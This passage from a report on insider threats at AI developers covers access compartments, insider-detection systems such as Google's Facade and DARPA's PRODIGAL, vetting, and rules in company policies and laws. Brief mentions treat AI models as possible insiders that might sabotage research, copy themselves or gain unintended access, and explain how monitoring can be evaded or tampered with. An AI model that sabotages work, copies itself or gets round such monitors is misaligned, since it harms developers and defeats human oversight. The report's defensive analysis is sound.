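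At the fourth level, the company encrypts each compartment separately, so even a privileged user in one compartment can't read files in another. Access to the most sensitive insights requires a second person or a team. The company also bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At the fifth level, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments.

Half of the hypothetical developer's staff, 500 people, can read most of its insights. If the company divided them and their work into five equal compartments, a researcher who left for a rival could take only about a fifth of the material. The loss would probably fall by less than four-fifths, because one short idea might be worth more than all the rest, and a rival could hire people from several compartments. Compartments are more valuable against an employee planted by a foreign state, who could spend years at the company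 and still learn about only one area.

Compartments don't stop people from talking, and research leaders and executives often need to know about several projects. A recorder in the room where they meet, like the one OpenAI found, could pick up secrets from many compartments. RAND recommends searching for unauthorised devices at SL3, for example monthly, but a recorder could go undetected for weeks between searches. Thiergart and colleagues require soundproofing in their secure areas and prohibit cameras, microphones and wireless devices there.

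Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ban on belonging to several top compartments especially difficult, because AI research often depends on combining ideas from different fields. Limiting who can see a project also endangers integrity, since fewer people can notice that an executive is giving a model a hidden loyalty. A few independent auditors with access to every compartment could reduce that danger, but a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to recruit them.

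### What each set of levels asks for

The table shows where each control first appears. Each insight level includes the measures from the weight level with the same number, so the second column lists only what the insight level adds.

| Control | RAND's weight levels | RAND's insight levels | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | SL1: basic roles; SL3: no permanent access to sensitive systems | Level 3: access for a single task | Five staff levels, based on access |
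| Second person | SL3: changes to sensitive code; SL5: nobody works alone with the system | Level 4: the most sensitive insights | Sensitive operations on weights; presence in secure areas |
| Use without copying | SL3 | Nothing further | Weights stay inside enclaves |
| Cap on outgoing data | SL3: some tools; SL4: every connection | Nothing further | Hardware cap, with no figure yet |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | Nothing equivalent | Yes, but current chips fall short |
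| Allowlisted software | SL4 | Level 2: browser extensions | All code in enclaves |
| Build records | SL4 | Level 4: reproducible builds | Signed code; records of data screening |
| Compartments | None for research | Level 2: informal; level 3: formal | Isolated network, with separate enclaves for weights |

A developer should combine several controls from the table rather than rely on one strong one. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each should hold even if all the others fail. A cap on outgoing data and a tool that prevents copying could count as two layers, but only if no single administrator can switch off both.

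The SL5 draft is also an incomplete defence against insiders. It treats AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves as insider threats, but leaves measures specific to them for later versions. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without government help, which is one reason they rely so heavily on approval by a second person.

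### Is security too slow?

Some former OpenAI staff think competition prevents companies from adopting such limits. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV. OpenAI employees had raised security concerns internally before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some who took their concerns to top executives and the board concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

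According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and pointed to its separate repositories for sensitive work and its reviews of internal tools. One person familiar with the matter said that in August 2026 OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve security infrastructure.

It is hard to judge from this how well OpenAI limits access. Most of the critics are anonymous, and dissatisfied employees are more likely to talk to reporters. In its reply, OpenAI doesn't say how many people can access the weights or what they can do with them. If the report about the engineers is right, OpenAI is now willing to give up some speed for security, but it may also have postponed a lot of the work.

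Other developers' plans don't prove that they have controls in place either. For example, Google DeepMind has proposed limiting how many people can access weights on their own, but the proposal doesn't show what the company has done. Thiergart and colleagues thank security leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic for contributing, but note that those leaders don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

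The critics are right that the highest levels would be slow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare their third level to existing practice at defence contractors. At the fourth level, staff could work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and the company would review their publications and restrict their foreign travel. At the fifth, nobody could work remotely on the protected insights, and some staff might have to live on site. The company would not relax these rules even if its systems were down.

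The experts in that study mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the cost for a particular company. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered measures such as shielded rooms essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or cost-effective. Openness also benefits developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve an open research culture because it attracts staff and encourages new ideas.

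Some controls slow work far more than others. Removing unused permissions, adding a second approver for 25 security administrators and signing releases would hardly affect most researchers. A ban on interactive coding near the weights, or strict compartments, would change their work every day. A developer under competitive pressure could reasonably postpone these more disruptive controls, but has little excuse for lacking the others.

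Developers can also begin some preparations for the strictest controls without slowing researchers down. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach the top security level within six months of deciding to do so. That is possible only if they have already built the secure facilities and ordered suitable chips, which can take years. A company could make those preparations now and impose the restrictions only once it decided that the danger justified them.

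## What can monitoring and vetting catch?

Even a developer that strictly limits access must let some people copy weights, edit training data and grant permissions. Monitoring can reveal when one of them misuses that access, and vetting can keep some dangerous people out of those jobs. Monitoring works best on rare, clearly defined acts, such as copying a whole model, and worst on misuse that resembles ordinary work. Vetting can expose a false identity, but there is little evidence that it can predict which honest recruits will later turn against the company.

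### What to record

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads of the weights | Someone opening checkpoints they don't need | Misuse by an engineer who reads them every day |
| Large transfers | A model leaving its usual location | A short document that explains a training method |
| Permission changes | An administrator giving himself access | Misuse of access that somebody already had |
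| Edits to code, data and rewards | Who changed what before a model began to misbehave | A harmful edit that looks like a normal one |
| Entry to rooms | A badge in use while its owner is abroad | What a visitor did inside |
| Requests to internal models | An evaluator asking for help with a crime | A request that resembles a legitimate test |

Each record should identify a person, not just a shared account. If an AI agent took the action, the record should also name the employee who directed it.

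The company also has to keep the records long enough. If Google had deleted its logs after 90 days, its investigators would have found no record of Ding's main series of uploads.

Some employers record far more than this. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* describes software on employees' computers that recorded about 1,000 actions per person per day, including logins, file access, emails, instant messages, printing, websites and running programs.

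### Rules, comparisons and decoys

A fixed rule raises an alarm whenever a particular thing happens. At the invented developer, only the 20 weight administrators have a reason to copy a full set of weights, so the security team could set an alarm for every copy and check each one against an approved request. Rules can be very accurate when they target a known kind of misuse, according to *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), an account of the insider threat detector that Google has used since 2018. But a company's systems and permissions change too fast for anyone to keep rules up to date for everything.

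The second method, anomaly detection, looks for behaviour that is unusual for a person or their group. Moving large files might be suspicious for a recruiter but not for an engineer who does it every day. Senator and colleagues tried several comparisons and got the best results by comparing each person's day with that person's other days.

Facade compares people with their colleagues. It describes each employee by the people they meet, review code with, or share a manager or cost centre with, and each document by the people who have opened it before. Two neural networks turn these descriptions into lists of numbers, and the further apart the lists are, the more suspicious the access. Google trains the networks to tell real accesses from invented ones, made by pairing one employee's description with a document that someone else opened, so it doesn't need examples of past thefts.

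Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, this training ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(document | person's circumstances) / P(document)

Suppose a certain training recipe accounts for one in 1,000 document openings at a company. In the post-training team it accounts for one in 50, a lift of 20. Among sales staff it accounts for one in 100,000, a lift of 0.01, so a salesperson who opens the recipe gets a high suspicion score. Dividing by P(document), the company-wide share, prevents a document from raising alarms merely because few people open it.

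The third method is to plant decoys, such as a folder labelled as an unreleased model that contains only random numbers. Nobody needs the folder for work, so the developer has reason to question anyone who opens it. Decoys are cheap and intrude very little on honest employees, although a curious researcher or an automated search tool can set one off. They mostly catch people who explore, since an engineer who already works with the real weights has no reason to search for them. Neither of the two field trials described below measured how well decoys work, so the case for them rests mainly on this reasoning.

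### Why most alarms are false

Suppose two of the invented developer's 1,000 staff are malicious, and a monthly test flags 90% of malicious insiders and 1% of everyone else. In an average month it flags 1.8 insiders (2 × 0.9) and about 10 honest employees (998 × 0.01), so only about 15% of the people it flags are malicious. Over a year it produces about 120 false alarms.

Almost everyone is honest, so even a test that wrongly flags only a small share of honest people produces more false flags than correct ones. The next table shows how the result varies between tests.

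| Insiders caught | Honest staff wrongly flagged | True flags a month | False flags a month | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.0 | 10 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 1 | 64% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 0.6 | 1 | 38% |

Cutting false alarms by 90% greatly raises the share of flags that are correct, while catching nearly every insider barely changes it. A test that misses 70% of insiders can be more useful than one that misses 10%, if its flags are credible enough for investigators to take seriously.

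The effect on staff depends on who gets the false alarms. If they are random each month, about 11% of honest employees (1 − 0.99^12) will be flagged at least once in a year. If they always flag the same ten unusual people, those ten will be under suspicion every month.

A flag should therefore lead to a quick second check, such as asking whether the employee has joined a new project. If the second check confirms 90% of the real insiders flagged and wrongly confirms 5% of the honest staff flagged, about 76% of the remaining suspicions will be right. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both flag people for working at night, the second adds much less.

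A small team could investigate 12 flags a month, but larger companies have too many to investigate them all. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of a company that logs 10 million events a day, where a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per event would produce 10,000 false alarms daily.

Nobody knows whether two in 1,000 is realistic. If the true number is zero, as it may be at many companies in many months, every flag is a false alarm.

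### Google's test on its own staff

The most relevant field evidence comes from a Google exercise in which 15 employees spent two weeks pretending to be malicious insiders. All had shown an interest in cybersecurity, and most were software engineers. They chose their own methods and used their own credentials to look for sensitive information outside their normal work. One of the four targets was AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Investigators later matched 980 logged events to the simulated attacks, including 325 events from attacks on AI research.

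Kantchelian and colleagues then measured how well Facade could pick out the 15 volunteers from a workforce of more than 100,000. With ten audits a day, it found three or four of them. If the auditors had worked every day for two weeks, they would have made 140 audits, and about one in 40 would have reached an attacker. This is a good result for such a large company, but Facade still missed about three-quarters of the volunteers.

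The result may also slightly overstate Facade's performance, because the researchers assumed that an auditor would always recognise an attacker. But Google also uses other detectors. Kantchelian and colleagues say that in its first weeks of use, Facade uncovered several serious incidents that nobody had suspected, though they give few details.

Google reduced false alarms by ignoring an unusual access when several people with similar colleagues had done much the same thing. For instance, a whole team can start opening unfamiliar documents when it takes on a new project. For requests to internal websites and services, this cut the lowest false-alarm rates by a factor of more than 20. The method assumes that several employees are unlikely to be malicious together, so it is less suitable for catching collusion.

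Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade can't detect misuse that is indistinguishable from a person's everyday work, and that it is unsuitable for catching a rogue employee who opens sensitive files directly related to his job. This is Facade's main weakness, and it is serious for an AI developer. Ding fits that description well, because he copied documents about systems he worked on, and Google was already using Facade at the time. Facade would have the same problem with the invented developer's 180 research engineers, who read weights as part of their jobs. Facade also doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents, because they have no meetings or managers to compare.

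### DARPA's trial at a real company

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for an earlier trial at an unnamed organisation with about 5,500 computer users. A separate team of experts wrote scenarios based on real cases and inserted matching activity into real employees' records. The researchers who built the detection system, PRODIGAL, learned the scenarios only after submitting their results. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, covers 16 months of data from between September 2012 and February 2014, with 54 insertions of 28 scenarios.

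PRODIGAL gave every user a daily suspicion score. The researchers measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen day with inserted misuse scores higher than a randomly chosen normal day. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Senator and colleagues found that in the first two months, some detectors reached 0.979 while others did no better than guessing. The best detector varied from month to month. Combining several detectors gave steadier results, with an average AUC of 0.87 across the cases of inserted misuse that Goldberg and colleagues compared.

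Even with an AUC of 0.87, the average day of misuse ranks below 13% of normal days, or about 19,500 days in a month with 150,000 user-days. Investigators need at least one of an insider's days to rank near the top, and sometimes one did. In each of two plots inserted into the October 2012 data, three colleagues stole information to start a company. The best detector ranked a day from one plot 13th and a day from the other 17th, so an analyst who read the top 20 would have had a lead on both.

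Detectors designed for particular crimes usually did worse than the combination, even when they matched the inserted scenario. In one case of theft using screenshots, the combination scored 0.93, while the detector for intellectual property theft scored 0.47. A developer that monitors only for the kinds of theft it expects could miss thefts in the same way.

Goldberg and colleagues couldn't measure the actual false-alarm rate because nobody knew whether any real employees were also misbehaving. About 0.2% of users in the early data had inserted misuse. This matches the example of two in 1,000, but the experts chose that share rather than observing it.

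### Why scores on simulated data are too high

Companies rarely share employees' logs, so most researchers use simulated ones. The most popular dataset comes from CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University that also led the team behind DARPA's scenarios. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one version covers 1,000 imaginary employees and nearly 33 million activities between January 2010 and June 2011. Seventy of the employees (7%) are insiders, who carry out 7,316 abnormal activities. The share of insiders is 35 times that in the earlier example.

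Recent detectors use language models to read such logs. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests one built at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. On CERT data, it caught 98.7% of malicious samples and wrongly flagged 2.2% of normal ones, and 93% of its flags were right. But the researchers kept fewer than 20,000 of the normal samples, and their figures imply that about a quarter of the test samples were malicious. At the same error rates, only about 8% of flags would be right at a company with two malicious insiders among 1,000 staff.

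False alarm rates also varied greatly between models. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.3 wrongly flagged 64% of normal samples. A smaller DeepSeek model wrongly flagged 16% on one version of the CERT data but only 2% on another, so a company can't assume that a model with a good test score will do as well on its own logs.

Li and colleagues also say that their system reduced manual review of logs at Xiaohongshu by about 90%. This is useful to an overworked security team, but a system can also reduce review by failing to flag real threats, and they don't report how many real insiders theirs caught or missed there.

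Simulated employees are also too predictable. Kantchelian and colleagues note that CERT's normal activity comes from random sampling under simple assumptions. Real staff change projects, help other teams and do unusual things for good reasons. *Chimera* (2025) describes a newer simulated set with 15 kinds of attack, which human reviewers rated as more realistic than existing sets. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) reports that detectors averaging an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT data averaged 0.83 on the newer set. (F1 combines the share of insiders caught with the share of flags that are right, and 1 is perfect.) *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used simulated system logs in which 1% of entries were insider activity. That is more realistic than a quarter, but still about 45 times the share in the full CERT data.

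Flynt tested ten language models on another simulated company with three insiders. Models with equally accurate final verdicts differed about 100-fold in how often they raised false alarms on normal activity. In one scenario, an attacker used a phone call to take over an employee's account. The weaker models detected the attack but blamed the employee, an error that could get an innocent person fired.

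### Unusual people and unusual acts

A detector may also flag people for being different. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) trained a language model on the records of simulated honest employees, so that it gave a high score to any day it predicted poorly. Each record included the employee's activity and a profile listing their place in the organisation and personality test results.

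Angdembay then tested how well the score separated each insider's bad days from the same person's normal days. With the profile included, the AUC was 0.684. Using behaviour alone raised it to 0.851 and improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders. The profile had mostly added noise about who the person was. The usual way of testing detectors largely hides this problem because more than 99% of its comparisons are between different people.

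Trying to explain why a detector raised an alarm may not help. Researchers can look for patterns inside a model that seem to drive an alarm, then remove them and see whether the score changes. Angdembay found that the result depended heavily on what the removal was compared with. In 33 of 34 runs, a fairly small change to that comparison eliminated most of the apparent effect or reversed it. An investigator shouldn't tell an employee's manager that the model "found insider behaviour" when it only flagged an unusual day.

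### Background checks and repeat vetting

A background check before hiring can confirm a candidate's identity, qualifications and past jobs, and sometimes reveal a criminal record. It is probably the best defence against a planted candidate with a stolen identity, like the North Korean IT workers mentioned earlier. But it can't reveal a motive that develops after hiring. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before Rongshu offered him a job, so a check at hiring could not have revealed the offer.

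Like monitoring, screening candidates' personalities for signs of future disloyalty would flag mostly honest people, because insiders are rare. Suppose an interview identified half of future insiders and wrongly rejected 5% of honest candidates. Among 1,000 candidates, two of them future insiders, it would reject one insider and about 50 honest people. No study described here shows that an interview can do even that well, so companies should use checks mainly to verify facts.

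Repeat vetting looks for changes after hiring, such as a new outside job, serious debt or pressure from a foreign official. It makes most sense when somebody moves into a powerful group. At the invented developer, the 20 weight administrators and 25 security administrators are few enough to interview every year. The company could also offer help with any problem that came up, because employees are more likely to admit to debts if they expect help than if they expect to lose their jobs.

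A private company can't see a government's intelligence files, so its vetting will miss some foreign agents. Gekker and colleagues list vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among the areas where companies and governments should cooperate. Their experts rated ten other areas as more important, including confidential computing and sharing information about incidents. This ranking suggests that the experts would not rely on vetting first, but it doesn't show that vetting fails.

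### Declaring other interests

Developers can also require staff to declare outside jobs, investments, companies they have founded and approaches from competitors or foreign governments. Honest employees may not realise that some of these matter, and a declaration lets the company change their access before a problem arises.

Requiring declarations does little against someone prepared to lie, as Ding did when Google's investigator questioned him. A false declaration can still be useful because it gives the company a clear reason to act without first proving theft. For its most powerful groups, the company could also check declarations against public company registers and programmes of industry events, such as the one that exposed Ding.

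### When somebody leaves

The evidence for procedures when people leave is stronger, though it comes from cases and simulations rather than controlled trials. The cases of Ding and Li, and the sabotage by dismissed employees that Shaw and Sellers describe, suggest that departures are a dangerous time. DARPA's trial included two simulated thefts by people about to lose their jobs, and PRODIGAL's combined detector scored 0.85 and 1.00 on them.

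Leavers are also a much smaller group to search. Suppose 100 people leave the invented developer each year and one of them is a malicious insider. The test with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would then give about 0.9 true flags and one false one, so nearly half of its flags would be right, compared with only 15% when it was applied to the whole staff.

The review has to cover more than the notice period. Ding's main uploads ended nearly eight months before he resigned, so a security team should check at least the past year of activity by anyone who had access to weights or valuable insights. The team should compare the files the person copied with their work at the time, and ask about anything that doesn't fit.

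When somebody resigns, the company should immediately remove any access they no longer need, and remove the rest on their last day, including laptops, badges, personal access keys and control of any AI agents. If it dismisses an administrator, it should remove all access before or during the dismissal meeting, without humiliating them. A final conversation about confidentiality is also worthwhile.

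### Privacy, nationality and whistleblowers

Critics of insider monitoring are right to worry. An employer that reads everyone's messages to find one thief learns a lot about people who have done nothing wrong. It may also lose researchers who can easily find work elsewhere, a drawback of strict personnel security that Gekker and colleagues recognise. None of the studies above measured how many people leave because of monitoring, so a company shouldn't assume that the number is either negligible or huge.

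Google's safeguards for Facade are a reasonable starting point. The detector excludes personal accounts, general browsing and private meetings, and ignores what documents say. Google explains the method to its staff and checks that certain categories of employees are not over-represented among those flagged. A developer could go further by hiding names from analysts until a second person agrees an investigation is justified. PRODIGAL's researchers worked with coded identities throughout.

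The consequences of an alert also need limits. The Xiaohongshu system can suspend an employee's access to the internal network before a person has reviewed the case. A brief suspension is defensible if an employee seems to be copying an entire model, but not every time someone's activity is unusual. Angdembay notes that CERT's guidance separates detecting an anomaly from the inquiry that confirms or refutes it.

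Using nationality as a warning sign is unfair and would work badly. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 staff come from a country the company distrusts, and assume, in the policy's favour, that each is three times as likely as anyone else to be one of the two insiders. Even then, more than 99.5% of the group would be innocent, and on average 1.1 of the two insiders would be outside it. A foreign intelligence service that learned about the policy could recruit from the other 800.

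Some governments threaten employees' relatives who live within their reach, which is the best argument on the other side. But this is a reason to protect employees, and it applies to anyone with family in such a country, whatever their passport. A company can offer all staff a confidential way to report pressure and promise that reporting it won't harm their careers.

Whistleblowers are the hardest problem, because a person gathering evidence of wrongdoing may look just like a thief. Both open documents outside their usual work, copy some of them and contact outsiders. Executives who wanted to hide a secretly loyal model or a decision to skip safety tests could use the monitoring system to find an employee who objected.

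One safeguard is a way to report concerns to someone independent, through a channel that the company doesn't record. The company should also forbid security staff from searching logs to identify people who use it, and keep any executive named in a complaint away from the investigation. A thief might claim to be a whistleblower, but hardly anyone needs a copy of the weights to prove misconduct. A developer can therefore monitor weights, permissions and releases closely without reading private messages, and lose little protection against the most damaging thefts. It would lose more protection against leaks of insights, which people often share in conversation, but reading messages would catch only some of those leaks.

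### Who monitors the monitors?

The invented developer's 25 security administrators can grant permissions and change logs, so a monitoring system they fully control provides almost no protection against them. Separation of duties means dividing such powers between people, so that whoever grants permissions can't delete the record of it and whoever investigates alarms can't switch them off.

Every system could send its records immediately to a second store that a different team runs and nobody can edit. Each record can include a hash of the one before it. If someone changes or removes an entry, the hashes no longer match, and anyone with an independent copy of the latest hash can detect the tampering. The second team should also get an alarm when records stop arriving. One of the test cases from DARPA's experts was an insider who circumvented the monitoring software. PRODIGAL's combined detector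 scored 0.98 on that case, which suggests that tampering with surveillance can itself be conspicuous.

AI developers should keep a separate log of searches of employees' records. An investigator should state a reason for each search, and someone outside the security team should review a sample. Otherwise a stalker, or a foreign agent looking for colleagues with debts, could easily misuse the system.

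Alarms about security staff should go to a different department, such as internal audit, and alarms about senior executives to the board or an outside auditor. If a company sent every alarm to the executives who make its daily security decisions, nobody could investigate those executives without their knowledge.

This still requires trust, since somebody has to run the second store and the auditor could be dishonest too. But it doesn't require an endless series of watchers. If the security team and the auditors can see what each other do, a single dishonest person in either group risks exposure by the other group, and hiding a theft takes at least two people.

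## What do company policies and laws require?

A developer can choose its own access limits, monitoring and vetting, but it may have publicly promised some of these measures, and a few laws now require them. Anthropic's May 2025 policy was unusually explicit about insiders, but it left out the staff who can access the model weights. The European Union's code of practice calls for background checks on those staff. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish a security plan and follow it, while the US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements and its power as a customer.

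### Anthropic's two classes of insider

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger precautions for more dangerous models. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model the company released under the policy's third level, ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), ASL-3 is meant to make models harder to misuse and to protect their weights "from being illicitly obtained". The security requirement therefore covers theft, but not an insider who corrupts a model without taking anything.

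Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May. It separated basic insiders, who can't get into the systems that process model weights, from sophisticated insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders, but put sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state out of scope. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

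"Sophisticated" is an odd name for this class, because membership depends on access, not skill. At the hypothetical developer of 1,000 people, 225 can access the weights, so even the most junior research engineer among them would be a sophisticated insider. The other 775 would be basic insiders, except any whom a state had recruited.

There is a decent argument for the exclusion, because stopping people whose jobs require access to the weights is very hard, and a narrower promise is worth more if the company can keep it. But Anthropic narrowed its promise in the same month it first had to keep it, which makes the change look less principled.

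The exclusion also applies only to Anthropic's commitments, and its actual security measures can go further. In October 2024 it published plans for ASL-3 security and said that many of the measures were already in place. It planned to end permanent high-level access to the weights. Staff who needed the weights would get temporary access after using a hardware login device, giving a reason and getting another employee's approval. The plans also included research tools that don't expose the weights, decoy weights, office sweeps for listening devices, and simulated insider attacks. Most of these measures would restrict a research engineer at least as much as a receptionist. However, the plans were non-binding, so Anthropic could drop any of them without breaking a commitment.

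### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

The footnote led to a public dispute over whether Anthropic was meeting its own standard. A critic pointed out that Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal its weights, and that its list of attackers included corporate espionage teams. Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies wanted the weights, the company's espionage team could have almost unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude. The critic concluded that Anthropic was breaching its policy.

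The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. Another participant thought even that was absurd, since stealing from a customer would be a felony and Microsoft would lose far more than it could gain. The critic replied that Volkswagen's managers had committed an enormous fraud over diesel emissions with less to gain. But Anthropic's promise made no exception for unlikely attackers.

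An Anthropic employee answered that the scenario was out of scope. Citing CISA's definition, the employee interpreted "insider" as anyone with authorised access, including a cloud provider's staff, so an executive who can reach the machines would be a sophisticated insider. The employee said that the main concern at this level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and that security that stopped most opportunistic attackers would be enough to contain that threat. The employee conceded that this interpretation might be idiosyncratic and promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version.

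The critic had asked between five and 15 people and said none of them read the policy that way. The critic estimated that the employee's reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded class, whereas readers had expected 50 to 100.

The employee's definition is sensible and close to the definition of an insider used here. But the policy refers to "internal employees" in its list of attackers and has separate requirements for models that run on a partner's premises, so the critic's reading was probably better. Who was right hardly matters to a defender, because Anthropic either promised to protect the weights from its cloud providers and hadn't shown that it could, or never promised to. Nobody in the exchange claimed that a cloud provider had tried to take the weights.

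### The company frameworks since then

Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. The new policy relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for the company, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic's published summaries of these four versions don't mention insiders, so they give no reason to think it has brought sophisticated insiders back into scope. The Sabotage Risk Report it published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February covers the danger of the model itself pursuing the wrong goals, not the danger of a dishonest engineer. Anyone who relies on Anthropic's security should check which attackers the company claims to withstand in its latest Risk Report, and ask directly about weight administrators if the report leaves them out.

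Outside checks on Anthropic have become somewhat stronger. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to publishing key material about its models, with sensitive details removed, and to seeking input from outside experts, which is a much weaker check than an audit. Since version 3.2, the policy has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, request an external review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer, but it doesn't require the trust to request a review.

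OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version requires security controls before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development if the capability is "Critical". The framework doesn't divide insiders into classes as Anthropic did. An internal group advises whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends security roughly equivalent to SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It recommends SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. RAND's levels cover insiders only from SL3 upwards. Google could therefore meet the recommended level for a model that could help someone build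 a weapon of mass destruction, yet have no particular defence against its own staff.

All three companies wrote these frameworks themselves and can change them. But since January 2026, a large developer can't publish a framework and then ignore it, at least in California.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

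That short clause covers theft and tampering and explicitly includes insiders, but it sets no standard for how good the security has to be. A developer that truthfully reported having only basic controls over its weight administrators might well comply. The clause also might not cover a data worker who plants a hidden behaviour, because his examples would change the weights through a training run the company had authorised.

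The California attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require an independent audit, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors. Developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. That risk could include an employee misusing an unrestricted model.

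California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft or modification of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer might therefore never have to tell the state that an engineer had sold a copy of the weights to a foreign laboratory.

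New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, so it also centres on a published framework. It is stricter in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which may give New York more staff able to judge a framework's quality.

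### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to have adequate security as well as describe it. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, compared with California's $1 million.

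The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet this duty. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer first sets a security goal that states which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders. It then adopts measures to meet the goal. Those that bear most directly on staff are:

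- Background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who might reasonably obtain such access, and on those who could reach the systems that control it.
- Explicit permission for every person and program with access to the weights, with an audit at least every six months.
- A limit on how many people can reach the weights through tools that don't restrict copying.
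- Training for staff in how to recognise and report insider threats.
- Checks of training data for signs of tampering.

Under the code, developers should also treat models as possible insiders and guard against a model that copies itself or sabotages their work. Developers may substitute other measures if these achieve the same objectives.

This is the only text here that singles out the people with the most access. At the invented developer, the background checks would cover at least the 225 people who can reach the weights. They probably wouldn't cover all 150 data and post-training staff, so protection against insiders in that group would depend mostly on the check for tampering. Neither measure would catch every insider.

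Outside scrutiny is stronger than in California but still limited. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, and the office can demand more information or evaluate a model itself. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it, even if no one has been hurt. But each developer sets its own security goal, and the office will depend heavily on what the developer chooses to tell it.

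### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to controls that monitor their models during training and deployment, particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers. The controls must also prevent the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, and the companies agreed to have an internal team check them.

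The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

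These commitments concern what models do, and the published milestones include no rule about which employees can access the weights or change a model. Some of the controls might still happen to catch an insider. For example, a monitor that detects a model breaking into another company's network should raise an alarm whether the model acted on its own or an employee told it to.

The accord might gain some legal weight without action by Congress. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. A court could then consider those commitments if someone harmed by a stolen model sued its developer for negligence, though no court has yet done so with this accord.

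A federal duty to report thefts is also possible. The government's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report to Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have to notify the government of security breaches and hacking incidents. Such a duty, if adopted, could close the gap in California's reporting rules.

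### The memorandum on national security

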